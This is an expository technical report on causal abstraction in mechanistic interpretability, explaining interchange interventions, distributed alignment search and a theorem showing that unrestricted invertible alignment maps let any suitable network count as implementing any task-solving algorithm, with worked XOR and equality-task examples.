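# Proofs that unrestricted alignment maps let any neural network count as implementing any algorithm

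## What it means to say that a network implements an algorithm

Under the standard of causal abstraction, a neural network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network's internal activations have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm's variables, given some translation between the two. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation may be any invertible function, every network that meets a few mild conditions implements every algorithm that solves its task, so the standard can't distinguish between those algorithms. They also trained translations that met the standard perfectly on language models with random weights.

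The standard belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to describe the inside of a trained network as a procedure that a person can follow. They can read every weight and activation, and can change any activation during a computation. They lack a description short enough to understand. An algorithm would provide one if it were true of the network, but correct outputs cannot prove that it is, because different algorithms often give the same answers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory as a common foundation for the field, partly to guard against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's internal workings.

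### Interventions on an algorithm

One example is a task that takes four objects, x₁ to x₄, as input. The correct answer is "true" if "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false, and "false" otherwise. So the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). Psychologists have long used this task to test relational reasoning, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used it to introduce the search method described below.

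An algorithm, in this literature, is a graph of variables without cycles. Arrows lead from the inputs through intermediate variables to the output, and a fixed rule computes each variable from its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The obvious algorithm for the equality task has two intermediate variables, which researchers call high-level variables:

$$v_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad v_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad y = [v_1 = v_2]$$

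Square brackets denote the truth value of the expression inside them. Other algorithms also solve the task. One has v₁ as its only intermediate variable and computes everything else in the last step. Another only copies x₁ into an intermediate variable and does all the computation in the last step. All three algorithms give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

An interchange intervention uses a base input, which the algorithm processes, and a source input, which supplies the value of one variable. Let the base be (A, A, B, C), so that v₁ is true, v₂ is false and the answer is false. Let the source be (D, E, F, F), so that v₁ is false, v₂ is true and the answer is also false. If the algorithm runs on the base but v₁ takes its value from the source, both variables are false. They agree, so the answer becomes true. Neither input gives that answer by itself, so a system that repeated its answer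 to one of them would fail this test.

Changing the source to (D, D, F, F) distinguishes the two-equalities algorithm from the copying one. In the two-equalities algorithm, borrowing v₁ now leaves the answer false, because the first pair matches in both inputs. In the copying algorithm, the borrowed value is the object D. The last step compares D with A, and because they differ, the answer becomes true.

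### Interventions on a network

A network processes its input layer by layer, and the hidden state at a layer is the vector of activations there. The simplest counterpart of the operation above in the network is to replace the activations of some neurons with the ones they have under the source input, then continue the forward pass. This works if the chosen neurons represent v₁ and nothing else, but often they do not, because one neuron can help represent several things and one quantity can be spread over many neurons.

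An alignment map deals with this. It is an invertible function, written φ, that turns a layer's hidden state into an equally long list of latent variables. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each high-level variable and leaves the rest unassigned. The intervention applies φ to the hidden states of the base and the source, overwrites the base's coordinates for the variable in question with the source's, applies the inverse of φ, and passes the result on to the next layer. With k source inputs, one for each variable that the experimenter replaces, the new hidden state is

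$$h' = \phi^{-1}\Big(P_0\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j\,\phi(h_{\text{source } j})\Big)$$

Here Pⱼ keeps the coordinates that belong to variable j and sets the others to zero, and P₀ keeps the coordinates taken from the base.

Consider a toy layer with two neurons. Let u₁ be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it does not, and let u₂ do the same for the second pair. Suppose the neurons hold (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and the rest of the network answers "true" when the first activation is larger in absolute value than the second. This network solves the task. The alignment map takes the sum and difference of the two activations, each divided by √2, which recovers u₁ and u₂. The map is its own inverse. The test below uses the same base and source as before.

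| | Neurons | Latent variables | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | (0, 1.41) | (1, −1) | false |
| Source (D, E, F, F) | (0, −1.41) | (−1, 1) | false |
| Base with first neuron swapped | (0, 1.41) | (1, −1) | false |
| Base with second neuron swapped | (0, −1.41) | (−1, 1) | false |
| Base with first latent variable swapped | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, −1) | true |

Swapping the latent variable gives the algorithm's answer under the matching intervention, which is true. Swapping either neuron alone does not, and swapping both only reproduces the source run. Geiger and colleagues made the same point in 2023 with a network that computes "p and q" after its weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees. With base (false, true) and source (true, true), copying the first neuron's activation from the source run into the base run leaves the output false, whereas the algorithm gives true.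 Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees before the swap removes the mismatch, so their first, negative result was due to the coordinates they had used.

The last row of the table contains what this report calls a recombined state, a hidden state built by joining latent variables from different inputs and mapping the result back. An unintervened state is one that the layer reaches when nothing in it is replaced. In the toy network, the recombined state is also an unintervened state, because any input with two unequal pairs produces (−1.41, 0). The procedure doesn't guarantee this, because the inverse map can send a new combination of latent variables to a hidden state that no input produces. The later layers will still turn that state into an answer.

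### From separate neurons to any invertible map

The formal definitions, which Sutter and colleagues adapt from work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, start from a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The core requirement is that two routes lead to the same place. One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the outcome. Or one can translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm:

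$$\tau\big(N_{I}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

N_I(x) is the state of the network on input x under intervention I, and the right-hand side is the algorithm under the translated intervention. Sutter and colleagues also require that inputs translate to themselves and that the network's output translates to the answer it gives the highest probability, so only the translation of the intermediate states is open to choice.

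*Constructive abstraction* is the strictest version. Each variable of the algorithm is assigned a set of neurons that doesn't overlap with any other variable's set, and τ computes the variable's value from that set alone. Some neurons may go unused. The toy network fails this test at its hidden layer because both neurons there depend on both equalities.

*Distributed abstraction* requires the same separation, but among latent variables instead of neurons. After an alignment map is applied, each high-level variable must have its own coordinates. The map acts on each layer separately, so it cannot move information between layers, and it must be invertible, so it cannot discard information. The definition places no other limits on the map. Leaving the neurons unchanged is an invertible map, so any network that passes the constructive test also passes this one.

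In their unrestricted form, both versions allow an experimenter to set the algorithm's variables to any values. *Input-restricted* distributed abstraction considers only values that actual inputs can produce, either directly or in the course of other interventions of the same kind. Researchers use this version in practice, and the theorem concerns it. It is practical because an interchange intervention copies only values that some input has produced, so the experimenter knows what each value should mean. If the source input makes v₁ false, then the copied coordinates stand for "false". Geiger and colleagues (2025) construct the translation of the intermediate variables this way and leave it undefined for every other activation. They add that if two inputs produce the same values in the coordinates for v₁ but different values of v₁ itself, the coordinates have no consistent meaning and the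 abstraction fails.

The restriction weakens the test but makes it finite in small cases. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand for the equality task with three possible objects, a triangle, a square and a pentagon. They assigned four neurons of the first hidden layer to each equality. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each equality. They used a program to confirm that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. With real-valued inputs or ordinary text, nobody can run every combination, so researchers test a sample.

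### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right map for a trained network in advance, so earlier studies tested candidate groups of neurons one by one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead finds the map by gradient descent. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether such explanations are unique, classes DAS as a "what-then-where" method, in which the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for a place in the network where it fits.

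The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many latent variables each high-level variable gets, a number known as the intervention size. (Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number along with the map.) Next comes a set of training examples. Each consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, a choice of which variables to replace, and the answer that the algorithm gives under that replacement. The network then processes the base with the corresponding swap among its latent variables, and the training procedure adjusts φ to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The loss is the cross-entropy

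$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{\text{examples}} \log p_N\big(y_A \mid h'_\phi\big)$$

where y_A is the algorithm's answer under the intervention and p_N is the probability that the network assigns to it when it continues from the recombined state h′. The gradient passes back through the later layers into φ, but the network's weights stay frozen, and so does the algorithm. Only the map changes.

The training signal comes entirely from the final answer. No term in the loss measures whether a coordinate looks like a truth value, or whether the recombined state resembles anything the network produces by itself. Sutter and colleagues point out that in DAS, a map with low loss counts as sufficient evidence that the abstraction holds, mostly regardless of how τ treats the intermediate variables.

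The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's most probable answer matches the algorithm's. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. For the two-equalities algorithm, Sutter and colleagues generated 1,280,000 interventions for training and 10,000 for testing. A third of them replaced v₁, a third v₂ and a third both, and each pair of objects matched half the time. A network that always gave the same answer would therefore score about 50%, which is the baseline for this task. Scoring on held-out interventions matters because a flexible map might memorise its training examples. In 2023, however, Geiger and colleagues reported scores for the equality task that came from the training data.

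The method is in current use on much larger models. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to find out how it answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" One of their high-level variables is the starting month. If the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", then borrowing the starting month should make the model answer "December", two months after October. Their maps are linear, so the general formula simplifies to

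$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R\,\big(R^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - R^{\top}h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length one, with k at most 8 for months. IIA for the starting month came close to 100% just before one component of layer 18 and fell by about 80 points just after it. They inferred that this component uses up the month in computing a sum. Conclusions about where a model does something often rest on contrasts of this sort, and the contrast depends on the kind of map. A more flexible one might well have recovered the month after layer 18 too.

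### Three assumptions about how networks store information

Sutter and colleagues connect the choice of map to three hypotheses about how a network holds information. One of these, the privileged bases hypothesis, is that individual neurons carry meaningful quantities. The matching alignment map is the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, so only the right neurons have to be found. Sutter and colleagues search for them greedily, adding one neuron per variable at each step and choosing the neurons that lower the loss most.

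Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes information in linear subspaces of activation space, which need not line up with individual neurons. The alignment map is then an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the space, possibly reflects it, and preserves all lengths and angles. The toy network above needed a map of this kind, and nearly all published work with DAS uses one, including the study of months.

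The non-linear representation hypothesis allows information to take any form at all. To search for it, Sutter and colleagues use a RevNet, or reversible residual network, as the alignment map. Aidan Gomez and colleagues designed this architecture in 2017 to save memory during training. Each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

F and G can be any small neural networks. The layer can be inverted by subtracting G(a′) from b′ to get b, then subtracting F(b) from a′ to get a. This inverse is exact for any F and G, so gradient descent can train them without constraints. Using more layers or wider ones makes the map more expressive.

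The definition of causal abstraction requires an alignment map to be invertible but does not require it to be linear. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues noted that their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), would remain well defined for non-linear maps that are invertible and differentiable, and said they used rotations for efficiency. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) likewise describes DAS with a general learnable, invertible function. By 2025 Geiger and colleagues were arguing that a theory that required linearity would be too restrictive, since it might rule out structure that is really there. They thought the usefulness of a given way of dividing up a network should be a hypothesis tested by experiment.

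Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a sequence in "onion" form. The size of a vector, rather than its direction, marks an item's position, and no linear subspace isolates a single item. Other familiar examples are weaker evidence of non-linear storage. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but the circle fits inside a two-dimensional linear subspace, and an orthogonal map can move that whole subspace from one input to another. Still, networks compute non-linear functions, and there is no general reason why everything they store should be linear.

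A non-linear map, however, can also do some of the computing. Suppose the toy network's first neuron instead holds u₁ and its second holds the product u₁u₂, which is 1 when the correct answer is true and −1 when it is false. The later layers read only the second neuron and answer "true" if it is positive, so the network has already computed the answer by this layer. The base from before gives (1, −1) and the source gives (−1, −1). With an orthogonal map that rotates by an angle θ, swapping the first latent variable leaves the second neuron at −1 − sin 2θ. This is never above zero, so the network never answers "true", which is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Adding a reflection does not help.

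Now let φ leave the first neuron unchanged and flip the sign of the second whenever the first is negative. This map is invertible, and its latent variables are u₁ and u₂. The base becomes (1, −1) and the source (−1, 1). The swap gives (−1, −1), the inverse turns that into (−1, 1), and the network outputs "true". The same happens for every other base and source, so IIA is 100%. The layer arguably did contain u₂, as a product of two activations. But after the swap, the inverse of φ compares the two equalities. By the definition, the network implements the two-equalities algorithm with both variables at this layer, although nothing later in the network compares them.

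## The theorem and how its alignment map is built

The sign-flipping map in the last example works for one network and one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that a working map exists for every network and algorithm that together satisfy five assumptions. Under these, their Theorem 1 states, the algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network. The assumptions are:

1. *Countable input space*: one could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
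2. *Input-injectivity in all layers*: different inputs always give different hidden states.
3. *Strict output-surjectivity in all layers*: from each layer on, some hidden state produces each possible output, with no tie for first place.
4. *Matchable partial orderings*: each high-level variable can have a neuron to itself, in a later layer than its parents, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
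5. *The network solves the task*: for every input, its most probable output is the correct one.

An algorithm for a task gives the correct answer on every input by definition, so the network and the algorithm agree as long as nobody intervenes. The theorem places no other condition on how either works. Why the assumptions are enough is a separate question from how far real networks satisfy them.

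Under the assumptions, some alignment map makes the network give the algorithm's answer in every interchange intervention that the definition allows, so IIA is exactly 100% across all of these interventions, not just a sample of them. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that gradient descent would find one.

### One number for every hidden state

The proof's alignment map puts everything into every latent variable, whereas researchers who use distributed alignment search hope to find one that holds only v.

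Suppose a layer has two latent variables, the first assigned to v and the second spare, and each hidden state the layer can reach has its own number. If the alignment map writes that number into both latent variables, hidden state 7 becomes (7, 7). An interchange intervention with base 7 and source 4 replaces only the first latent variable, giving (4, 7).

This pair identifies both the source and the base, which together determine the algorithm's answer under the matching intervention. The inverse of the map then has to turn (4, 7) into some hidden state. Without an intervention, the two numbers are always equal, so no input produces this pair. The inverse can therefore send the pair to any unused hidden state, and the proof uses one from which the later layers produce the algorithm's answer.

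The inverse map works as a lookup table. The source selects a row, the base selects a column, and the entry is a hidden state that produces the desired output. Every entry can be chosen freely except those where the source and base are the same. Those must return the original hidden states, where the network gives its ordinary output. The network's behaviour could conflict with the algorithm's only at those entries, and the fifth assumption rules that out.

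### A network with four inputs

For example, suppose a network takes two bits, a and b, as input and has one hidden layer with two neurons. It outputs 1 if the first neuron's activation is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Input ab | Hidden state | Output | Number | Latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 01 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | (3, 3) |
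| 11 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |

The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Its second activation equals a but has no effect on the output.

One algorithm for XOR copies the first bit into an intermediate variable, v = a, and then outputs v XOR b. Let the first latent variable belong to v. If v takes its value from a source input, the algorithm's answer is the source's a XOR the base's b. Four sources and four bases make 16 interventions, and these are the answers the network has to give:

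| Source | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, source and base are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the entries 0, 1, 1, 0 are the network's ordinary outputs. The other 12 entries correspond to recombined states, whose latent variables are a pair (j, i) with source number j and base number i. Each must be assigned a hidden state. A simple rule is to send (j, i) to (2, 10j + i) if its table entry is 1 and to (−2, 10j + i) if it is 0. The first activation then has the right sign, and the second keeps the 12 hidden states distinct. None of them coincides with the four original hidden states, whose first activations are 1 or −1.

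Without an intervention, the base input 01 and the source input 10 both give the output 1. When v is set to its value from the source, the algorithm computes 1 XOR 1 and outputs 0. In the network, the base has latent variables (2, 2) and the source has (3, 3), so replacing the base's first variable with the source's gives (3, 2). The inverse map sends this pair to (−2, 32), and the network outputs 0. The network and the algorithm also agree on the other 15 interventions.

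A different algorithm for XOR sets v = a AND b, and then outputs (a OR b) AND NOT v. In words, the answer is 1 if at least one bit is 1 but not both. When v comes from a source, the algorithm combines the base's "a OR b" with the source's "a AND b", which gives a new table:

| Source | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
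| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal is unchanged, as it must be for any algorithm that computes XOR. Seven of the other 12 entries are different. Flipping the sign of the first activation in seven of the 12 places makes the network implement this algorithm instead. For instance, the pair (3, 2) now goes to (2, 32) instead of (−2, 32). The network, the numbering of its hidden states and the latent variable assigned to v stay the same. Again, all 16 interventions match.

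The algorithm doesn't have to be sensible either. The 12 entries off the diagonal can be filled with zeros and ones in 4,096 ways. Each of these tables belongs to some algorithm, such as one that copies both bits into v and then looks up its answer from v and the input. Under the definition, this small network implements all 4,096 algorithms at the same layer.

Neither algorithm has an invertible linear map that passes the test, although both have a non-linear one. Under a linear map, swapping a latent variable shifts the base's hidden state by an amount that depends only on the difference between the hidden states of source and base. For the first algorithm, this difference is (0, 1) both for base 00 with source 11 and for base 01 with source 10, so the shift is the same. In the first case the answer should be 1, so the shift has to raise the first activation from −1 to above zero. In the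 second the answer should be 0, so the shift has to lower the first activation from 1 to zero or less. No shift can do both, and linear maps fail for the second algorithm in the same way on base 01 with source 00 and base 10 with source 11.

### The proof for several variables and layers

The general proof has to handle several variables, several layers and possibly infinitely many inputs. Sutter and colleagues first assign exactly one latent variable to each high-level variable, in a later layer than the latent variables assigned to its parents. They leave at least one latent variable unassigned in every hidden layer, and keep the assignment fixed while they construct the maps.

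The fourth assumption guarantees that such an assignment exists by requiring the network to be large enough. The two-equalities algorithm needs one hidden layer with at least three neurons, and a chain of five intermediate variables, each computed from the one before, needs five hidden layers. The spare latent variable preserves the base. In a layer with a single neuron, swapping its only latent variable would replace the whole hidden state, so the network would produce the same output as it does for the source.

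The maps are then built one layer at a time. This is a proof by induction, in which three conditions hold at the input and, if they hold at one layer, can be made to hold at the next. For an input x and a set of interventions I, let A_v(x, I) be the value that the algorithm gives to variable v under the matching interventions, and let A(x, I) be its final answer. At layer ℓ, let h be the hidden state and z its latent variables. The conditions are:

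$$
\begin{aligned}
(1)\quad & \tau_v(z_v) = A_v(x, I) && \text{for every variable } v \text{ assigned to layer } \ell \\
(2)\quad & \operatorname{argmax}\, N_{\ell:}(h) = A(x, I) \\
(3)\quad & g_u(z_{\text{spare}}) = A_u(x, I) && \text{for every variable } u \text{ assigned to an earlier layer}
\end{aligned}
$$

Condition 1 requires that a variable's own latent variable determines its value, through some function τ_v. Condition 2 requires that the part of the network from layer ℓ on, written as N with the subscript "ℓ:", gives the algorithm's answer as its most probable output. Condition 3 requires that the spare latent variables determine the values of all earlier variables, including the input. The definition of abstraction requires only conditions 1 and 2. The induction also needs condition 3, because a variable in a late layer may depend on values from much earlier layers.

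Condition 2 covers interventions up to and including layer ℓ. The other two conditions concern states before any intervention at layer ℓ itself, and two short lemmas extend them to the states after a swap there. A swapped latent variable holds a value it also held in some other run, so the same function τ_v decodes it. Interventions never overwrite the spare latent variables, so g_u still works on them.

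At the input, the map is the identity and no intervention takes place. Condition 1 holds trivially and condition 3 has nothing to apply to. Condition 2 is the assumption that the network solves the task.

At layers with no high-level variable assigned to them, the map is again the identity. Condition 2 carries over from the previous layer because the network continues its computation. Condition 3 carries over because of injectivity. Each hidden state at this layer comes from only one hidden state at the previous layer, so one can trace it back and read off the earlier values.

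Despite the name "input-injectivity", this step also needs injectivity on the hidden states that come from interventions at earlier layers. A layer could keep apart all the states that inputs produce by themselves and still merge two recombined ones, and then the tracing would fail.

### Numbering the states and placing the recombined ones

The main part of the construction deals with the layers that have high-level variables. For each of these layers, Sutter and colleagues first define the map on the unintervened states, including those that follow interventions at earlier layers. They then define its inverse on the recombined states.

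For the unintervened states, the map must be injective in every dimension separately, so two different hidden states must differ in every latent variable. The four-input example does this by writing a state's number into both latent variables. Such a map always exists if the states are countable, because each state can be given its own real number.

With this map, condition 1 holds because a single latent variable identifies the whole hidden state, which by injectivity identifies the hidden state at the previous layer. By the induction hypothesis, that earlier state determines the values of all earlier variables, including the parents of v, and the algorithm's rule for v computes its value from theirs. Condition 3 follows by the same reasoning from any spare latent variable. Condition 2 carries over from the previous layer as long as there is no intervention at the current layer.

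The function τ_v that decodes v can therefore be very complicated. It has to identify a hidden state from one number, trace that state back through the network and then apply the algorithm's rule. The definition of abstraction allows this because it requires only that such a function exists.

What remains is condition 2 for interventions at the layer itself. Here the inverse map has to satisfy three requirements:

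- It sends every recombined state to a hidden state that no unintervened run reaches.
- It never sends two recombined states to the same place.
- From the chosen place, the rest of the network produces the answer that the algorithm gives under the matching intervention.

The first two requirements make the map invertible, and the third gives condition 2. For the third to make sense, the latent variables of a recombined state must determine the algorithm's answer. They do, because the overwritten ones determine the new values of their high-level variables, and the spare ones determine the input and everything the algorithm computed before this layer. These values are enough to complete the algorithm's computation.

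The construction also needs enough room, and here the proof relies on a counting argument. Cantor showed that infinite sets come in different sizes. A set is countable if its members can be listed, as the whole numbers can. The points on a line cannot all be listed, even in an infinite list, and neither can the points in any small region of space.

If the inputs are countable, so are the states the alignment map must cover. Each intervention is a finite set of choices: which latent variables to replace and, for each one, an input and some earlier interventions from which to take its new value. Countably many inputs therefore allow only countably many interventions and resulting states.

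The available places are uncountable. By the third assumption, every output y has some hidden state h* from which the network gives y a strictly higher probability than any other output. Suppose the two highest probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. If each probability changes by less than 0.2, half the gap between them, y remains the most probable output. Neural networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the hidden state keeps the changes in probability below 0.2. Every hidden state in some small ball around h* therefore produces y, and the ball contains uncountably many points. Removing the countably many already in use still leaves uncountably many.

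This also explains the first assumption. If the inputs formed a continuous range, their hidden states might fill the whole region that gives a certain output, leaving no room there for the recombined states.

With finitely many inputs, one can count the entries. If the inputs produce n hidden states at a layer with k high-level variables, each variable's latent variable has n choices and the spare latent variables together have n more, giving n^(k+1) combinations. Of these, n are unintervened states and the rest need places. The XOR network has n = 4 and k = 1, so 16 − 4 = 12 combinations need places. In the equality task with 81 inputs, if both equalities belong to the same layer, the number is 81³ − 81 = 531,360.

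The numbers grow much faster with several layers. With four inputs and one high-level variable in each of three successive layers, the first layer has 16 combinations. Each can lead to a different hidden state at the second layer before any intervention there, so the second layer has 16 states to number and 256 combinations. The third layer has 65,536 combinations.

### Extending the map to the whole space

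An alignment map must be defined for every possible hidden state, but the map built so far covers only the unintervened states and the points chosen for recombined ones. The last step of the proof extends it to an invertible map of the whole space.

In the XOR example, the map so far takes 16 hidden states to 16 pairs of latent variables. As points in the plane, these two sets overlap only at (1, 1), which is both the hidden state for input 10 and the pair of latent variables for input 00. The map can leave every point outside these 31 where it is. It is still undefined at 15 of the latent-variable pairs, such as (2, 2), and no point yet maps to 15 of the hidden states, such as (1, 0).

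Sutter and colleagues match the two groups by applying the inverse map repeatedly until the result is outside the set of latent pairs. Starting from (2, 2), the inverse gives (1, 0), which is outside the set, so the extended map sends (2, 2) to (1, 0). Starting from (3, 3), the inverse gives (1, 1), which is a latent pair. Applying the inverse again gives (−1, 0), so the extended map sends (3, 3) to (−1, 0). Every point in the plane now has exactly one image and is the image of exactly one point.

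With infinitely many states, a chain of this kind might never end, but the result does not depend on the routine. Removing a countable set of points from either the space of hidden states or the space of latent variables leaves a set of the same size as the whole space. A one-to-one matching between the two remainders therefore exists, and any such matching completes the map.

### Where the algorithm's answers come from

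To carry out this construction for a real network, someone would need to know every hidden state the layer can reach, the algorithm's answer under every possible intervention, and a supply of hidden states that lead to each output. The answers in the table come from running the algorithm. In the XOR example, the pair (3, 2) leads to the output 0 because whoever filled in the table worked out 1 XOR 1, a step that no part of the network performed.

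The network does contribute hidden states that distinguish all the inputs and include some that produce each output. But every network that satisfies the assumptions contributes this much, whatever computation its weights perform. The proof does not depend on how the later layers turn a hidden state into an output. A perfect score under such a map is therefore no evidence that the network works like the algorithm, since the same network would score perfectly for any other algorithm that solves the task and fits into its layers.

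Such maps satisfy the requirement that latent variables have a consistent meaning because the construction never uses a number twice. Each number belongs to a single hidden state, so it always goes with the same value of v. In a more natural alignment, many inputs would share a value, such as "the first pair matches", and a map could fail the requirement.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature's input side, which determines its value for each input, from its output side, which determines how that value affects the output. They adopt a definition of a faithful feature as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They argue that a feature can pass the intervention test without being faithful, and they cite the 2025 theorem as one reason. In the theorem's construction, the alignment map supplies the connection between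 the two sides. It reads the source's identity from one hidden state and picks another hidden state with the required effect.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls the maps "rather gerrymandered" but suggests that the proof could serve as a recipe for interventions. In principle, somebody who followed it could change one of the algorithm's variables in the network while leaving the others as they were, and this control would be perfect for every intervention in the table. But to fill in the table, they must already know which hidden states lead to which outputs. They could then get any output they liked by inserting one of those states directly, without an alignment map.

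The control is also fragile. Changing one activation by a thousandth can break the alignment without affecting the network's own output. In the XOR example, the extended map differs from the identity at only 31 points. If the hidden state for input 01 were (1.001, 0) instead of (1, 0), the network would still output 1, but the alignment map would leave this state unchanged because it is not one of the 31 points. With 01 as the source and 00 as the base, the swap would then give (1.001, 1). The inverse map would leave that unchanged too, and the network would output 1, while both algorithms output 0.

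In 2025, Sutter and colleagues called the construction a form of "extreme overfitting" because it needs perfect information about the hidden states and the network's structure. They noted that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. In their abstract, they still call the unrestricted notion of causal abstraction "trivial and uninformative".

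A similar result holds when researchers compare two models instead of a model and an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if two language models count as having equivalent interpretations whenever some suitable set of causal variables exists, then all models with the same outputs are equivalent. This is because one can always choose a description with only two variables, the input and the output, and this description is identical for both models. Both results follow from definitions that require only that an alignment map or a set of variables exists, without restricting which ones are allowed.

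The obvious remedy is to limit the alignment map, so Sutter and colleagues define a version of abstraction that depends on a chosen family of maps, V. An algorithm is an input-restricted V-abstraction of a network if some map in V passes the test. Theorem 1 covers the case in which V contains every invertible function. The proof does not establish whether the result holds for a smaller family, because the map it constructs may lie outside that family.

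Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm then depends heavily on which functions V excludes. Excluding discontinuous maps, such as the extended map in the XOR example, would not help when there are finitely many inputs. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible function can map any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length, so it can reproduce every entry in a finite lookup table. But restricting V to linear maps rules out both algorithms in the XOR example.

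## Whether real networks meet the theorem's conditions

The theorem applies only to networks that meet all five of its assumptions. Language models come close to meeting them all, while small networks with real-valued inputs break the first and often the second. In several places, however, the construction works under a weaker condition than the assumption states, so when a network violates an assumption, the construction may fail for only a few interventions.

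### Countable inputs

A language model's inputs are finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so one can list them by length. There are finitely many digital images of a given size, because each colour channel has 256 possible values. In the equality task as Sutter and colleagues ran it, however, each object is a vector of four real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. In exact arithmetic nobody can list them all, so the theorem does not strictly cover their first experiment.

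The proof uses the countability of inputs to guarantee unused hidden states for every output, but a continuous range of inputs can also leave such states. In the equality network, the first hidden layer is a linear function of the input, so the hidden states of all inputs fill a bounded region, and every state outside it is unused. If some of these unused states lead to "true" and others to "false", the construction still works at that layer, because a line has enough points to give every state in the region its own number. Sutter and colleagues do not prove this case.

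Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so the sets of possible inputs and hidden states are both finite, and the proof can no longer rely on an unlimited supply of values. A 32-bit latent variable has at most about 4.3 billion values, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token prompts. The proof's map gives every hidden state its own value in a single latent variable, so with 32-bit numbers it cannot exist for all prompts of even that length. Assigning more latent variables to each high-level variable solves this problem. For example, 488 of them have enough combinations of values for every 1,000-token prompt. In their language-model experiments, Sutter and colleagues assign half of the layer's dimensions to the high-level variable.

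### What a collision between inputs changes

Input-injectivity rules out collisions, in which two inputs share a hidden state. If inputs 01 and 10 shared a hidden state in the XOR network above, the network would still compute XOR, but the layer would no longer record which bit was 1.

The algorithm that copies the first bit now fails. With base 00, the algorithm outputs 0 if the source is 01 and 1 if the source is 10. The network has the same two hidden states in both cases, so its output must be the same. Because of conflicts like this, no alignment map can match more than 10 of the 16 interventions. The algorithm that computes "a AND b" treats 01 and 10 alike in every intervention, and a suitable map still matches all 16.

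The unrestricted test can distinguish two algorithms when a layer has discarded information that one of them needs. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every layer preserves all information about the input, even details irrelevant to the answer. The most important empirical question about the theorem's assumptions is therefore how much information real networks discard.

### Injectivity with random weights

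Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, then alternates attention blocks, which move information between tokens, with small networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Each block normalises its input, computes an output from the normalised values, and adds that output to the original input. This addition is called a residual connection.

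Some of these operations discard information. LayerNorm, the normalisation step, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread, so it gives the same result for a vector and twice that vector. But Sutter and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that a transformer is injective with probability one if its weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.

The proof goes block by block. Take an MLP block and two different vectors, h and h′, at the same token position. Let u and u′ be the activations that they produce just before the MLP's last weight matrix, W. If u and u′ are equal, the block adds the same vector to h and h′, and they remain different. If u and u′ differ in some coordinate i, the two results can have the same first coordinate only if

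$$W_{1i} = \frac{h'_1 - h_1 + \sum_{j \neq i} W_{1j}\,(u'_j - u_j)}{u_i - u'_i}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on W₁ᵢ, so it is a fixed number once all the other weights are set. A draw from a continuous distribution equals any given number with probability zero. The same argument works for attention blocks, with the attention output matrix in place of W. In the embedding step, two tokens collide only if a random coordinate of one vector equals the corresponding coordinate of the other.

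This deals with one pair of states. Countably many inputs give countably many pairs, and a countable sum of zeros is still zero. The last step would fail for a continuous range of inputs, so the argument uses the first assumption again here.

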